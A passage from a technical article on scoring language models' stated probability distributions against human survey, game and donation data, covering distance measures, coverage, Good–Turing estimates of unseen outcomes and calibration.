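| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

Most general-purpose models did better when they stated the distribution, as in the opinion surveys. In a game that asks the player to divide $100 with a stranger, 11 of the 20 models had the same simulated score, 25.8, probably because each gave the same amount nearly every time.

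Centaur-70B is a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Across all nine tasks, it ranked second of 20 models on simulated distributions and last of 17 on stated ones. The standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of the human value, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. Training on individual choices seems to have taught it to vary its answers as people do, but not to describe that variation. It may also have lost some general ability, since it scored 38% on an economics test where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%.

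Across the 17 models, the two rankings correlated at 0.51. Models that simulate people well tend to describe them well, but Centaur has one ability and very little of the other.

### Donations

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. They had nine models play the person being persuaded, each with the persona of a real participant, while GPT-4.1 played the persuader. They compared the final donations with those from 200 human conversations.

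In the verbalized sampling runs, the model wrote several possible replies with probabilities at every turn, and software chose one to continue the conversation. The score was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any amount, between the share of people who gave that amount or less and the share of simulated donors who did.

| Method | Average distance from human donations |
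|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.390 |
| List of replies without probabilities | 0.287 |
| Five replies, chosen by stated probability | 0.246 |
| Model decides how many replies, chosen with equal chances | 0.198 |
| Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on human conversations | 0.119 |

The distribution prompts made the simulated donations more realistic, but the stated probabilities may have contributed little. For all nine models, choosing a reply with equal chances worked better than using the stated probabilities. The two methods also differed in the number of replies, so the comparison doesn't show that using the probabilities made the results worse. The probabilities applied to single replies, and nobody asked the models to state how much people would donate.

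The models didn't get much better at predicting individuals either. The average error per conversation fell only from 0.649 with direct prompts to 0.628 with stated probabilities. The simulated population had a more realistic mix of amounts, but the models still couldn't predict which people would be generous.

### How accurate is the reference?

These scores treat the human data as the truth, but a survey only estimates what the population would answer. With 100 respondents, the 49% for magazines in the *Family Feud* example has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 6-point difference between magazines and newspapers has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so another 100 people could easily have put newspapers first.

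The book ratings come from even fewer people. The 346 raters each saw 26 of the 235 books, or about 38 ratings per book. Since 30 random draws had an average TV of 0.115 from their source distribution, 38 draws would average about 0.10. A model that stated the population's exact preferences would still score about 0.10 on the books, and worse for a subgroup such as Democrats, which has fewer raters.

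The personality test in *BehaviorBench* has a similar problem, because the task of predicting answers from demographics uses 1,000 answers to 50 questions, or about 20 per question. The researchers resampled the human answers and estimated that sampling error alone would produce a distance of 0.26. The best stated distributions scored 0.36, so much of their apparent error may come from the small samples. In the games, sampling error accounts for about 2.0 points, far less than any model's distance.

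A larger sample doesn't help if its respondents don't represent the population the model is asked to describe. Half the respondents in the full personality dataset were 22 or younger. A model could describe adults in general correctly and still get a poor score because the respondents were mostly young. Weighting can correct for some of this, but only for attributes the survey recorded and only if the researcher uses the weights.

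*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses unweighted counts from the World Values Survey, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each country. On its scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1's stated distributions scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. The missing weights alone probably don't explain a difference that large, but weighting could change the order of countries with similar scores.

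The match also depends on whether the prompt specifies the population. With English prompts that didn't mention China, the models scored an average of 0.81 against Chinese respondents. Telling them to answer as someone from China raised it to 0.84, and also writing the prompt in Chinese raised it to 0.86. Liu and colleagues found that switching to the local language helped in over 82% of their comparisons across ten countries. A low score without such instructions may mean only that the model was describing some other population.

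### Results the model may have memorised

Pew publishes its survey results, and OpinionQA has been public since 2023, so a model's training text may include the exact percentages, along with news articles about them. A model that had memorised the results could score very well on OpinionQA but poorly on new questions, which are mostly what people want to use stated distributions for.

The book ratings offer a partial check for memorisation, because Meister and colleagues collected them for their study and the models couldn't have learned them in training. Telling the models which group to imitate helped less with the books than with OpinionQA, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of Pew's results. However, the crowd workers showed the same pattern, and they are unlikely to have memorised Pew's percentages. Perhaps someone's party just reveals less about their taste in books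 than about their opinion on a political question.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that stated distributions may be less accurate for populations outside the training data, and that nobody can check this in advance for a population without survey data. A cleaner test would be to record a model's stated distributions before a survey and then score them against its results. The questions would also have to be new, because public opinion often changes slowly and a memorised result from last year could still be nearly right.

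Scoring against an old survey can also penalise a model for being up to date. If support for a policy has risen from 40% to 55% since the survey, a model that states 55% gets a worse score than one that states 40%. The prompt should therefore give the date of the survey.

### Wording and honesty

Meister and colleagues list question wording and social desirability among the limits of survey data. Social desirability is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

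A stated distribution should be scored against answers to the same question, with the same options, because a few words can change the answers a lot. Without "besides books", the most common answer to the *Family Feud* question about reading would presumably be books, and the shares for magazines and newspapers would be much lower. Wording effects are usually less obvious in opinion questions. The same people might answer a survey about "helping the poor" differently from one about "welfare", even if the researcher considers both to measure support for the same policy.

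People who hide their views or behaviour cause a different problem. Suppose 20% of people have cheated on an exam, but a quarter of them deny it. The survey result is then 15%. Scored against the survey, a model that states 20% is off by 5 points even though it is right about people's behaviour, while a model that states 15% gets a perfect score.

The prompt should specify which figure the model is to estimate. "What share of people have cheated?" and "What share would admit to it in a survey?" have different correct answers, and survey data can directly check only the answer to the second. If a model's figure is higher than the survey's, the model may have corrected for dishonest answers or just overestimated, and the gap alone can't show which.

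Records of behavior avoid part of this problem. The economic games and the donations show people's choices rather than their descriptions of those choices, though people may still be more generous when they know researchers are watching.

### Knowing people and behaving like them

A good match with human data shows that a model can describe people. The model's guess about how Republicans would rate a book needn't reveal its own preferences, just as the crowd workers' guesses didn't reveal how they would rate the book themselves.

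In the games, GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated first moves were 24.9 points from the human ones on average, but its stated distribution was only 6.5 points away. To get the simulated moves, the researchers told the model that it was a player and asked what it would choose, without giving it a persona.

These two figures also set a minimum distance between the stated distribution and the model's own moves. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so if both scores used the same human data, that distance is at least 24.9 − 6.5, or 18.4 points. The stated distribution therefore describes people fairly well but is a poor prediction of what GPT-5.6 Sol does when it plays.

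The researchers had asked the model how people's moves would be distributed, so it didn't misreport anything. It might have stated a different distribution for its own moves.

A stated distribution that matches human data would be better evidence about the model if the model also behaved like people, but human data can't show whether it does. Suppose 30% of human players keep all the money in a game, and two models both state 30%. One model might keep the money in 30% of its own games and the other might never keep it, but both would get a perfect score.

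## Measuring the distance between two distributions

To score a stated distribution, a researcher has to combine its differences from the reference into one number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which of two models scores better.

Suppose a survey asks how often people read a newspaper, and 50% say daily, 30% weekly, 15% monthly and 5% never. One model has collapsed and answers "daily" 95% of the time and "weekly" 5%. A second model gives each answer 25% of the time.

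### Six measures

In the formulas below, p is an outcome's probability in the reference, q is its probability in the model's distribution, and Σ denotes a sum over all outcomes.

The total variation distance is ½ Σ |p − q|. For the collapsed model, this is (0.45 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45, so 45% of its answers would have to change to match the survey.

The KL divergence from the reference to the model is Σ p ln(p/q). It is how much more surprised, on average, someone would be by people's real answers if they believed the model's probabilities instead of the reference probabilities, where the surprise at an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. The same quantity appears in logarithmic scoring of forecasts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The collapsed model gives no probability to "monthly" or "never", so its KL is infinite.

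The KL divergence from the model to the reference, Σ q ln(q/p), averages over the model's answers instead. For the collapsed model, it is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30), or 0.52. It is finite because people in the survey gave both of the model's answers, and it would be infinite if the model gave an answer that none of them gave.

People often call minimising the first KL "mass covering", because it heavily penalises a model that leaves out a common outcome, and minimising the second "mode seeking", because a model can do fairly well with a few common outcomes. GX-Chen et al. caution that these labels are too simple for reward training with a KL penalty, where the penalty also helps determine the target.

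The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The midpoint gives some probability to every outcome that either distribution allows, so the divergence is always finite. It ranges from 0 to ln 2 (0.693 nats). The collapsed model scores 0.154 nats, or 0.22 bits. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.39 for the value in nats, so papers need to specify which version they use.

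The squared Euclidean distance is Σ (p − q)², or 0.29 for the collapsed model. It equals the chance that two draws from the reference match, plus the chance that two draws from the model match, minus twice the chance that one draw from each match. Arabi and colleagues taught a small model to sample using a reward designed so that training reduces this distance on average. Squaring gives small errors very little weight. Leaving out an outcome with a probability of 1% directly adds only 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for TV.

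When the outcomes lie on a line, one way to calculate the Wasserstein distance is to compare running totals. The survey's totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 after the first three answers, and the collapsed model's are 0.95, 1 and 1. The differences add up to 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70, so the model's answers would have to move an average of 0.70 steps along the scale to match the survey's.

| Measure | Collapsed model | 25% for each answer |
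|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference to the model | infinite | 0.24 |
| KL from the model to the reference | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon (nats) | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.29 | 0.115 |
| Wasserstein (steps) | 0.70 | 0.75 |

### When the outcomes have an order

The collapsed model scores better only on the Wasserstein distance, because the other model assigns 25% to "never" instead of 5%, and most of that excess has to move to distant answer options.

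This result depends on treating the four answers as equally spaced. If "daily", "weekly", "monthly" and "never" stand for 30, 4, 1 and 0 days a month, the collapsed model is off by 12.35 days and the even split by 7.6. The even split is now better because the step from weekly to daily is much larger than the others.

The other measures ignore order. If a model moved 45 percentage points from "daily" to "weekly", its TV would be 0.45, the same as if it had moved them to "never". The Wasserstein distance would be 0.45 steps for "weekly" and 1.35 for "never". For amounts of money, ages or agreement on a five-point scale, putting answers further from where they belong is clearly worse, so Wasserstein is usually the better choice.

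*BehaviorBench* uses the Wasserstein distance because it reflects both the average and the shape of a distribution. When Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed people's ages from their personality scores, the distribution of its guesses was 1.67 years from the real one, while its average error for an individual was 10.5 years. The Wasserstein distance can be much smaller because it pairs guesses with ages in whatever way minimizes the total difference, even if a guess and its paired age belong to different people.

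Wasserstein distance makes little sense for "Name a US state" because states have no natural order. Alphabetical order would make Alabama and Alaska neighbours, so confusing them would count as a small error. If every pair of states were one step apart, the Wasserstein distance would equal TV. Survey answers such as "don't know" cause a similar problem because they have no natural place on the scale.

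### What stands in for the zeros

Researchers can't usefully average an infinite KL with other scores, so they often replace zeros with a small number, called a floor. The collapsed model's KL from the reference is 1.16 with a floor of 10⁻³ and 4.39 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰.

The two answers that the model never gives account for a combined 20% of the reference distribution. Each tenfold reduction in the floor therefore adds 0.20 × ln 10, or about 0.46, to the score, so the score can grow without limit even though the model hasn't changed.

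A floor is effectively a guess about how rare the missing answers are. If an answer never appears in 200 runs, its probability could easily be 1%, but a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ sets it to one in ten billion. An alternative is to add half an answer to every count. If the collapsed model gave 190 "daily" and 10 "weekly" answers, the adjusted counts would be 190.5, 10.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the KL would be 0.97. Half an answer is also arbitrary, but it makes the estimate for a missing answer depend on the number of runs.

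The other measures in the table don't need a minimum probability for answers that the model leaves out. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) uses the L1 distance, which is twice the TV distance, because KL is very sensitive to rare events and to differences in which outcomes have nonzero probability.

### The US-state scores

The size of the floor explains most of the high KL scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for direct answers in the US-state test, 14.886 for GPT-4.1 and 16.160 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Their account of the experiment doesn't give the floor, so the estimates below are recalculated from their published figures.

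The KL divergence from the counts (p) to Claude's answers (q) is Σ p ln p − Σ p ln q. The first sum must be about −3.47, because a uniform distribution over the fifty states scored 0.438, and 0.438 − ln 50 ≈ −3.47.

For the second sum, suppose that California, Texas and Ohio, the only states Claude named, have 8%, 5% and 3% of the mentions. Together they contribute about 0.34. The other 47 states have 84% of the mentions, and with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ they contribute 0.84 × 23.03, or 19.34. The KL is then −3.47 + 0.34 + 19.34 = 16.21, very close to the published score.

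Those three shares are assumptions, but they can't be very far off if the floor is a round number like this one. A floor of 10⁻⁹ would fit only if the three states had about 6% of the mentions. That is the average for any three states, and these should have more because they rank second, fourth and ninth. A floor of 10⁻¹² would fit only if they had about 31%, which would make the counts too uneven for the uniform distribution to score only 0.438.

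With the same shares and a floor of 10⁻³, Claude would have scored about 2.7 instead of 16.2. The score is also very sensitive to single answers. Claude said "Ohio" once in its 500 direct answers, and without that answer its score with the smaller floor would have been about 0.5 higher, an increase four times the entire score of its stated distribution (0.122).

The stated distribution is still much closer to the counts when measured by TV. By Pinsker's inequality, TV can't exceed √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.122 means a TV of at most 0.25. With the assumed shares, the TV for the direct answers would be about 0.87. Unlike KL, TV doesn't make the direct answers look more than a hundred times as far from the counts as the stated distribution.

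The scores against a uniform distribution have a different problem. Claude's 0.892 for direct answers equals the KL to a uniform distribution over only the three states it named:

ln 3 + 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.048 ln 0.048 + 0.002 ln 0.002 = 0.892

Over all fifty states, the first term would be ln 50 and the result, also recalculated from the published shares, would be 3.71. Claude's stated distribution scored 0.412 against uniform, so the direct answers are nine times as far from uniform over fifty states, compared with about twice as far using the published scores.

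Leaving out the states a model never names rewards collapse. A model that always said California would score a perfect 0, because its answers would be uniform over the one state it named. The calculation also uses the KL divergence from the model to the reference, but the scores of 14.9 and 16.2 must use the divergence from the reference to the model.

Missing answers can also dominate the KL scores in the larger test of 40 questions, where list prompts averaged 4.27 and distribution prompts 3.50. If the floor was again 10⁻¹⁰, the whole difference could arise because the distribution prompts found answers with 4% more of the reference probability.

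Zhang and colleagues released a script for the state-name task, so other researchers could repeat the test and report TV alongside KL.

### What averaging hides

The scores of 0.122 for Claude and 0.132 for GPT-4.1 are for averages of ten stated distributions. Someone who asks a model once gets a single distribution, which may be much less accurate.

Suppose the reference is 50% A and 50% B. Five of a model's lists give A 80% and the other five give it 20%. Their average has a TV of 0, but each list has a TV of 0.30. For both TV and KL, an averaged list can't score worse than the separate lists do on average, so the single state lists must have averaged at least 0.122 in TV and 0.132 in KL.

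Averaging also fills in missing outcomes. If nine lists leave out Wyoming and the tenth gives it 1%, the average gives it 0.1%. The KL of the average is then finite, although nine of the ten lists would have an infinite KL on their own.

Averaging the lists can show whether a model consistently overstates or understates certain outcomes. Researchers should also score each list separately, as Arabi and colleagues did, to measure how accurate the list from a single request is.

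### Sampling error adds distance

Even a perfect sampler rarely matches its target exactly. With 200 tosses of a fair coin, its expected TV is about 0.03. With 200 draws from fifty equally likely outcomes, it is about 0.19. For N draws, the expected TV is roughly

Σ √(p(1 − p) / (2πN))

so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many draws.

Sampling error can make a comparison between stated and sampled distributions unfair. When the target is uniform over fifty outcomes, a model that states exactly 2% for each gets a TV of 0, but a model that samples from the target perfectly gets about 0.19 from 200 draws. We can't use this difference to judge which model is better.

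Arabi and colleagues correct for sampling error by reporting excess TV, which is the measured TV minus the TV expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate the expected TV by simulation. They used 500 draws for most tests and up to 5,000 for some. Without the correction, a model that sampled perfectly would still appear to do worse on a target with many outcomes than on a coin flip.

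The correction is exact on average for a perfect sampler, but it can subtract too much from a poor sampler's measured TV. If a model tosses heads 60% of the time when the target is 50%, its true TV is 0.10. With 200 tosses, the measured TV also averages almost exactly 0.10, because the sampling errors above and below 60% nearly cancel. Subtracting the 0.03 correction lowers this to 0.07.

With very few draws, a collapsed model can get a better excess TV than a perfect one. Suppose one answer has a probability of 60% and 400 others have 0.1% each. A model that always gives the common answer has a TV of 0.40. A perfect sampler with 20 draws averages about 0.44, because each rare answer it draws makes up at least 5% of the sample instead of 0.1%. The collapsed model therefore has an excess TV of about −0.04, compared with an average of 0 for the perfect sampler. Arabi and colleagues prove that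 this can also happen in training, where for some targets a reward based on the TV of a small group of answers is higher for a model that never gives the rarest ones.

The squared Euclidean distance avoids this problem because researchers can estimate its sampling error from the draws and remove it without bias, even if the model is wrong. In the same example, the corrected distance averages 0 for the perfect sampler and 0.16 for the collapsed model.

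Sampling error is worse for KL. In 200 draws from fifty equally likely outcomes, even a perfect sampler misses at least one outcome more than half the time, which makes the KL from the reference infinite. If probabilities are floored at 10⁻¹⁰, each missing outcome adds 0.38 to the KL.

### Scores between a baseline and a ceiling

A TV of 0.10 is hard to interpret on its own because it might be excellent for one survey question and poor for another. A scaled score compares it with two reference points, usually the TV someone could achieve without any knowledge and the smallest TV the data can distinguish from zero.

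Plečko and colleagues built such a score for a benchmark published in November 2025. The benchmark tests models on 169 tasks from ten datasets about the US population, covering topics such as health, jobs, spending and crime. One task is to estimate how many people of a given age have ever used marijuana.

A score of 0 means that a model does no better than giving every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no questions, the model is instead compared with always giving the more common answer a probability of 100%, if that is closer to the data. To set the top of the scale, the researchers draw new samples from the dataset (bootstrapping) and measure how far each one is from the original. A score of 100 corresponds to the distance that only 5% of these samples exceed.

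A model's score depends on where it falls between the two:

score = 100 × (baseline distance − model distance) / (baseline distance − ceiling distance)

Anything below 0 counts as 0, and anything above 100 counts as 100. In the newspaper example, the even split has a TV of 0.30. If the ceiling distance is 0.04, a model with a TV of 0.10 scores 100 × 0.20 / 0.26, or 77. The collapsed model scores 0, because its TV of 0.45 is worse than the baseline. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the ceiling distance that the text describes. It would give the first model 67 and allow a score of 100 only for an exact match.)

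On tasks that vary one characteristic at a time, such as age, the best model averaged 22 when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters. When they asked models to state the probability, in ranges five percentage points wide, the best average was 41. On tasks that combined several characteristics, the scores were 17 and 33. Asking for probabilities directly worked better here, as it did with opinion surveys.

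The choice of baseline can greatly change a score. Suppose 3% of people have a condition and a model states 6%. An even split is off by 47 percentage points, so with that baseline the model would score about 94, ignoring the ceiling. Always answering "no" is off by 3 points, and so is the model, so with this stricter baseline the model scores 0.

Plečko and colleagues also tried a baseline that gives every group the true population average. On 63 tasks that combined several characteristics, it scored 46, higher than GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the open models they tested. Making this baseline the zero point would reduce almost all the models' scores to about 0. That would be a good test of whether models can tell how rates differ between groups, but a harsh test of their general knowledge, because the baseline gets the true average from the data and the models have to estimate it.

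Treating every negative score as 0 can also hide improvements. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 access to web search on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it still scored 0 on all of them. Its answers could have moved much closer to the data without beating the baseline, and the unscaled distances would show whether they did.

*BehaviorBench* also uses bootstrapping to estimate the smallest distance that sampling error would allow, but divides the models' distances by this lower bound. The best distance on each task averages 4.6 times the lower bound, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. But the ratio also depends on the amount of human data. Four times as many human answers would roughly halve the lower bound and nearly double the ratio, even if the models' predictions stayed the same.

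## Coverage: which responses the stated list includes

People who use a distribution prompt to find rare responses need the list to include them. Researchers measure this with coverage and usually report precision too.

Zhang and colleagues define Coverage-N as the share of all valid answers that appear at least once in N responses. Precision is the share of the N responses that are valid. It is easy to raise either score while ignoring the other. For "Name a US state", 100 responses of "California" have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.02. If the 100 responses are instead the 50 states and 50 foreign cities, precision falls to 0.5 and coverage rises to 1.

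*Evaluating for Diversity in Question Generation over Text* (2020) describes the same problem in software that writes questions about a sentence. Given "Germany won the 2014 world cup", a program could ask who won or which event Germany won. If the score only measures whether each generated question matches a reference question, a program that always asks who won gets a perfect score. The paper adds a second average, over the reference questions, of how similar each one is to the closest question the program wrote. This measures coverage even when the wordings don't match exactly.

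### Full marks for a flat list

Neither coverage nor precision uses probabilities. A list that names every state once scores 1 on both, whether it gives Wyoming 0.2% or 40%.

A flat list, which names each valid answer once, can score higher on coverage than correct sampling. Suppose one of 50 valid answers has a probability of 51% and the other 49 have 1% each. In 100 draws, a perfect sampler has a 63% chance of producing any particular rare answer, so its average coverage is 0.64, compared with 1 for the flat list.

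Ignoring probabilities makes sense when all the answers should be equally common. *SimpleStrat* (2024) introduced CoverageQA, a set of questions intended to have equally likely answers. Ignoring probabilities makes less sense when the reference is uneven, as with the frequency of state names in web text.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use a measure that does depend on probabilities. They raise e to the power of the entropy of the valid answers, which gives an effective number of equally likely answers, and divide by the number of valid answers. A distribution that gives California 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other 49 states has a coverage of 1 but scores only 0.04 on this measure, because its effective number of answers is about two out of 50. But an even spread still scores highest, because they assume all valid answers are equally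 desirable.

A stated distribution over a fixed set of options almost automatically covers all of them. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) simulated panels of up to 500 survey respondents. The models never chose 66 of the 128 answer options when they had to commit to answers, but they gave every option some probability when asked for probabilities. On one set of questions, though, the probabilities were substantially further from the human data than the committed answers were.

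### The 40-question test

Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage and precision in their test of 40 questions. Ten of the questions came from CoverageQA, and they wrote the other 30 in the same style, each with at least 20 valid answers. The list and distribution prompts asked for 20 answers at a time, so the 100 responses per question took five calls. These are the averages over eight models:

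| Method | Coverage | Precision | KL from text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.10 | 1.00 | 14.43 |
| One answer per turn of a conversation | 0.51 | 0.96 | 5.38 |
| List prompt | 0.64 | 0.96 | 4.27 |
| Distribution prompt | 0.67 | 0.96 | 3.50 |
| Distribution prompt over several turns | 0.71 | 0.96 | 3.22 |

(Answers that a method never produced probably account for most of the large KL scores.)

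The list prompt improved coverage about 95% as much as the distribution prompt did. The remaining difference of 0.03 is small, but the distribution prompt scored higher for seven of the eight models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.67 with the list prompt and 0.66 with the distribution prompt.

Coverage also depends on how much the five lists overlap. For a question with 50 valid answers, five identical lists of 20 would cover 0.40 of them, while five random lists of 20 would cover about 0.92.

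These scores all count only the answers, so a model could have given every answer the same probability without changing its score. The test therefore shows whether asking for probabilities changes which answers appear, but it doesn't measure how good the probabilities are.

### Do the numbers add anything?

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared requests for all possible answers with requests that also asked for each answer's probability. They put the request either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before that message.

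They used 23 simple questions with a fixed set of answers and 92 open-ended requests, such as for a joke. Since nobody can list every valid joke, they scored the open-ended responses by adding up the quality ratings of the distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. These are the scores after 100 answers, in percent:

| Model and location of the request | Simple, list | Simple, with probabilities | Open-ended, list | Open-ended, with probabilities |
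|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's message | 92.4 | 93.8 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 92.8 | 87.2 | 16.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Asking for probabilities helped in some cases and hurt in others. For GPT-4o on the simple questions, moving the list request from the user's message to the system prompt lowered the score by 16 points, far more than adding probabilities to either version did. Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain list, or worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

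The combined score for distinctness and quality can be higher for many mediocre answers than for a smaller number of good ones. On another set of open-ended prompts, the small model OLMo 2 1B gave an average of 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 distinct answers with an average quality of 5.0. OLMo's combined score was 23.8%, higher than Claude's 20.8%.

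There is some evidence that asking for numbers changes the rest of a response. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models for several estimates of how likely a statement was to be true. Two OpenAI models gave estimates with about half the spread when they didn't have to assign each one a weight. This result may not apply to lists of trees or jokes, since the models were estimating a probability.

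Zhang and colleagues also found a larger benefit on a harder task. They asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to 50 school mathematics problems. The share of its solutions that were wrong in a new way was 0.18 with direct prompts, 0.41 with list prompts and 0.50 with distribution prompts.

But the numbers don't seem to need to be probabilities. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (where lower means more likely). With the standard distribution prompt, the definition made little difference to coverage on the open-ended questions.

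So most of the gain in coverage comes from asking for many answers at once. The best reason to include probabilities is that they can show which answers are common, as they did for the US states, but coverage can't measure that benefit.

A distribution prompt also doesn't bring out everything a model could produce. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of aligned models with the corresponding layers from before post-training. Even with the same verbalized sampling prompt, the modified models gave more diverse answers than the originals while keeping high precision.

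### What a short list leaves out

The standard verbalized sampling prompt asks for only five responses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five jokes about coffee have stated probabilities of 0.12, 0.07, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to 0.47, which leaves 0.53 for all other jokes. Rescaling the five to sum to one would raise the most likely joke from 0.15 to 0.32 and give every unlisted joke a probability of zero.

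If the five entries were random draws, a response with 1% probability would have only a 5% chance of being among them. Its absence from the list is therefore very weak evidence that the model wouldn't produce it.

Longer lists improve coverage but can still be far from complete. The distributions Huang and colleagues collected included only about 35 of the 300 airports.

Another option is to ask only for unlikely responses, those below a set probability. Zhang and colleagues tried limits from 90% down to 1% on the open-ended questions. They didn't go lower because the models then often returned nothing. For GPT-4.1, coverage was highest with a limit of about 10% and fell slightly at 1%. Precision generally fell as the limit was lowered.

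### What the reference leaves out

A reference built from samples is incomplete too. Running a prompt 100 times probably won't produce every outcome the model can. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this, because resampling the same 100 replies can't add an outcome that isn't among them. For this reason, Huang and colleagues gave their count of airports without an interval.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the outcomes that appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of those that didn't appear:

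unseen probability ≈ number of outcomes seen once / N

If 12 outcomes appear once each in 100 runs, Turing's estimator gives a 12% chance that the next run will produce an outcome not yet seen. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

One way to see why it works is to compare each of the 100 replies with the other 99. A reply's outcome is missing from the others if it occurred only once, which is true of 12 replies. So about 12% of replies are new to someone who has seen 99 others.

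The algebra gives the same result. An outcome with probability p appears exactly once in N runs with probability N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Summing over all outcomes and dividing by N gives

Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

which is exactly the expected unseen probability after N − 1 runs. *Forking* (2026) uses this identity to estimate how often a passage of text will continue in a new way, and points out that after a single draw the estimate is always 100%.

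The 12% is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, for any distribution, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N) with probability at least 1 − γ. For N = 100 runs and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this bound is 0.52, so the unseen probability could be anywhere from 0 to 64%. With 10,000 runs, the bound falls to 0.05. Errors are often much smaller than the bound. In simulations with two artificial distributions, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate closely followed the true value.

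Ohio was the only state Claude named exactly once in its 500 direct answers about US states, so the estimated total probability of the 47 states it never named is 1/500, or 0.2%.

The method gives the total probability of the missing outcomes but doesn't identify them. The 12% could be 12 outcomes with a probability of 1% each or 120 with 0.1% each. It is very unlikely to be a single outcome, because an outcome with a probability of 12% would almost certainly have appeared in 100 runs.

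The estimate also requires independent runs and a sensible rule for grouping replies. If a single run lists 20 different trees, each outcome appears once, so the formula would give an unseen probability of 100% even if no other trees existed. Separate runs can produce the same error if the researcher counts every difference in wording as a new outcome.

An incomplete reference makes a good list look worse. Suppose a model states its own distribution perfectly, but outcomes that hold 12% of the probability never appear in the researcher's 100 runs. The total variation distance between the stated distribution and the one estimated from those runs is then at least 0.12.

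### False positives

Sometimes a list includes a behaviour that never appears in the reference. This may be a false positive, meaning the model doesn't behave that way, or a real behaviour that the sample missed.

For the 40 questions, Zhang and colleagues could check each answer against a set of valid ones, but a model may not give every valid answer. A list of all 50 states has a precision of 1 when scored against the valid answers. When scored against the three states in Claude's 500 direct answers, its coverage is still 1, but its precision is 3/50, or 0.06.

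A question such as how a model might behave under pressure has no equivalent of the map, so a researcher has to rely on samples. Suppose a list gives a behaviour a probability of 0.5%, and it doesn't appear in 100 runs. If the 0.5% is correct, there was a 61% chance of missing it. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the 0.5% was correct or that the behaviour never happens should still give the 0.5% a 38% chance of being correct. If the behaviour were also absent from 1,000 runs, that would fall to 0.7%. Even then, the behaviour could be real but occur only once in 10,000 runs, so the stated probability would be too high. Token probabilities or importance sampling can sometimes settle such cases with fewer runs.

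False positives may be more common among the rarer entries. Liu and colleagues found that answer quality declined further down a list. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined the tokens Qwen3.5-35B could choose at one point in a story and used another model to judge which led to valid text. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so including more valid tokens also meant including more invalid ones. This study measured token probabilities rather than stated lists, but precision fell similarly when Zhang and colleagues asked for less likely answers.

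Precision can also understate how many entries on a list are wrong, because it counts each repeat of an answer. Suppose 96 of 100 responses are valid and include 20 distinct answers, while the other four are each a different invalid answer. Precision is 0.96, but four of the 24 distinct answers, or 17%, are wrong. The 17% matters more to someone checking the list for unusual behaviour, because they would examine each distinct answer once.

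## Calibration and scoring rules for stated probabilities

A list can include every answer a researcher cares about and still give those answers poor probabilities. The usual test of the numbers themselves is calibration. Stated probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p, events with a stated probability of p happen a fraction p of the time:

Pr(event happens | stated probability = p) = p

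If a model states 70% on 200 occasions, for example, the event should happen on about 140 of them.

### Correct or drawn?

The definition doesn't specify the event. For a list of answers, it could be "this answer is correct" or "the next response drawn from the reference is this one".

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early paper on stated confidence, defines calibration by correctness: when a calibrated model states 90%, its answer is right 90% of the time. In verbalized sampling, the probability stated for a response, such as "California", should match how often that response is drawn.

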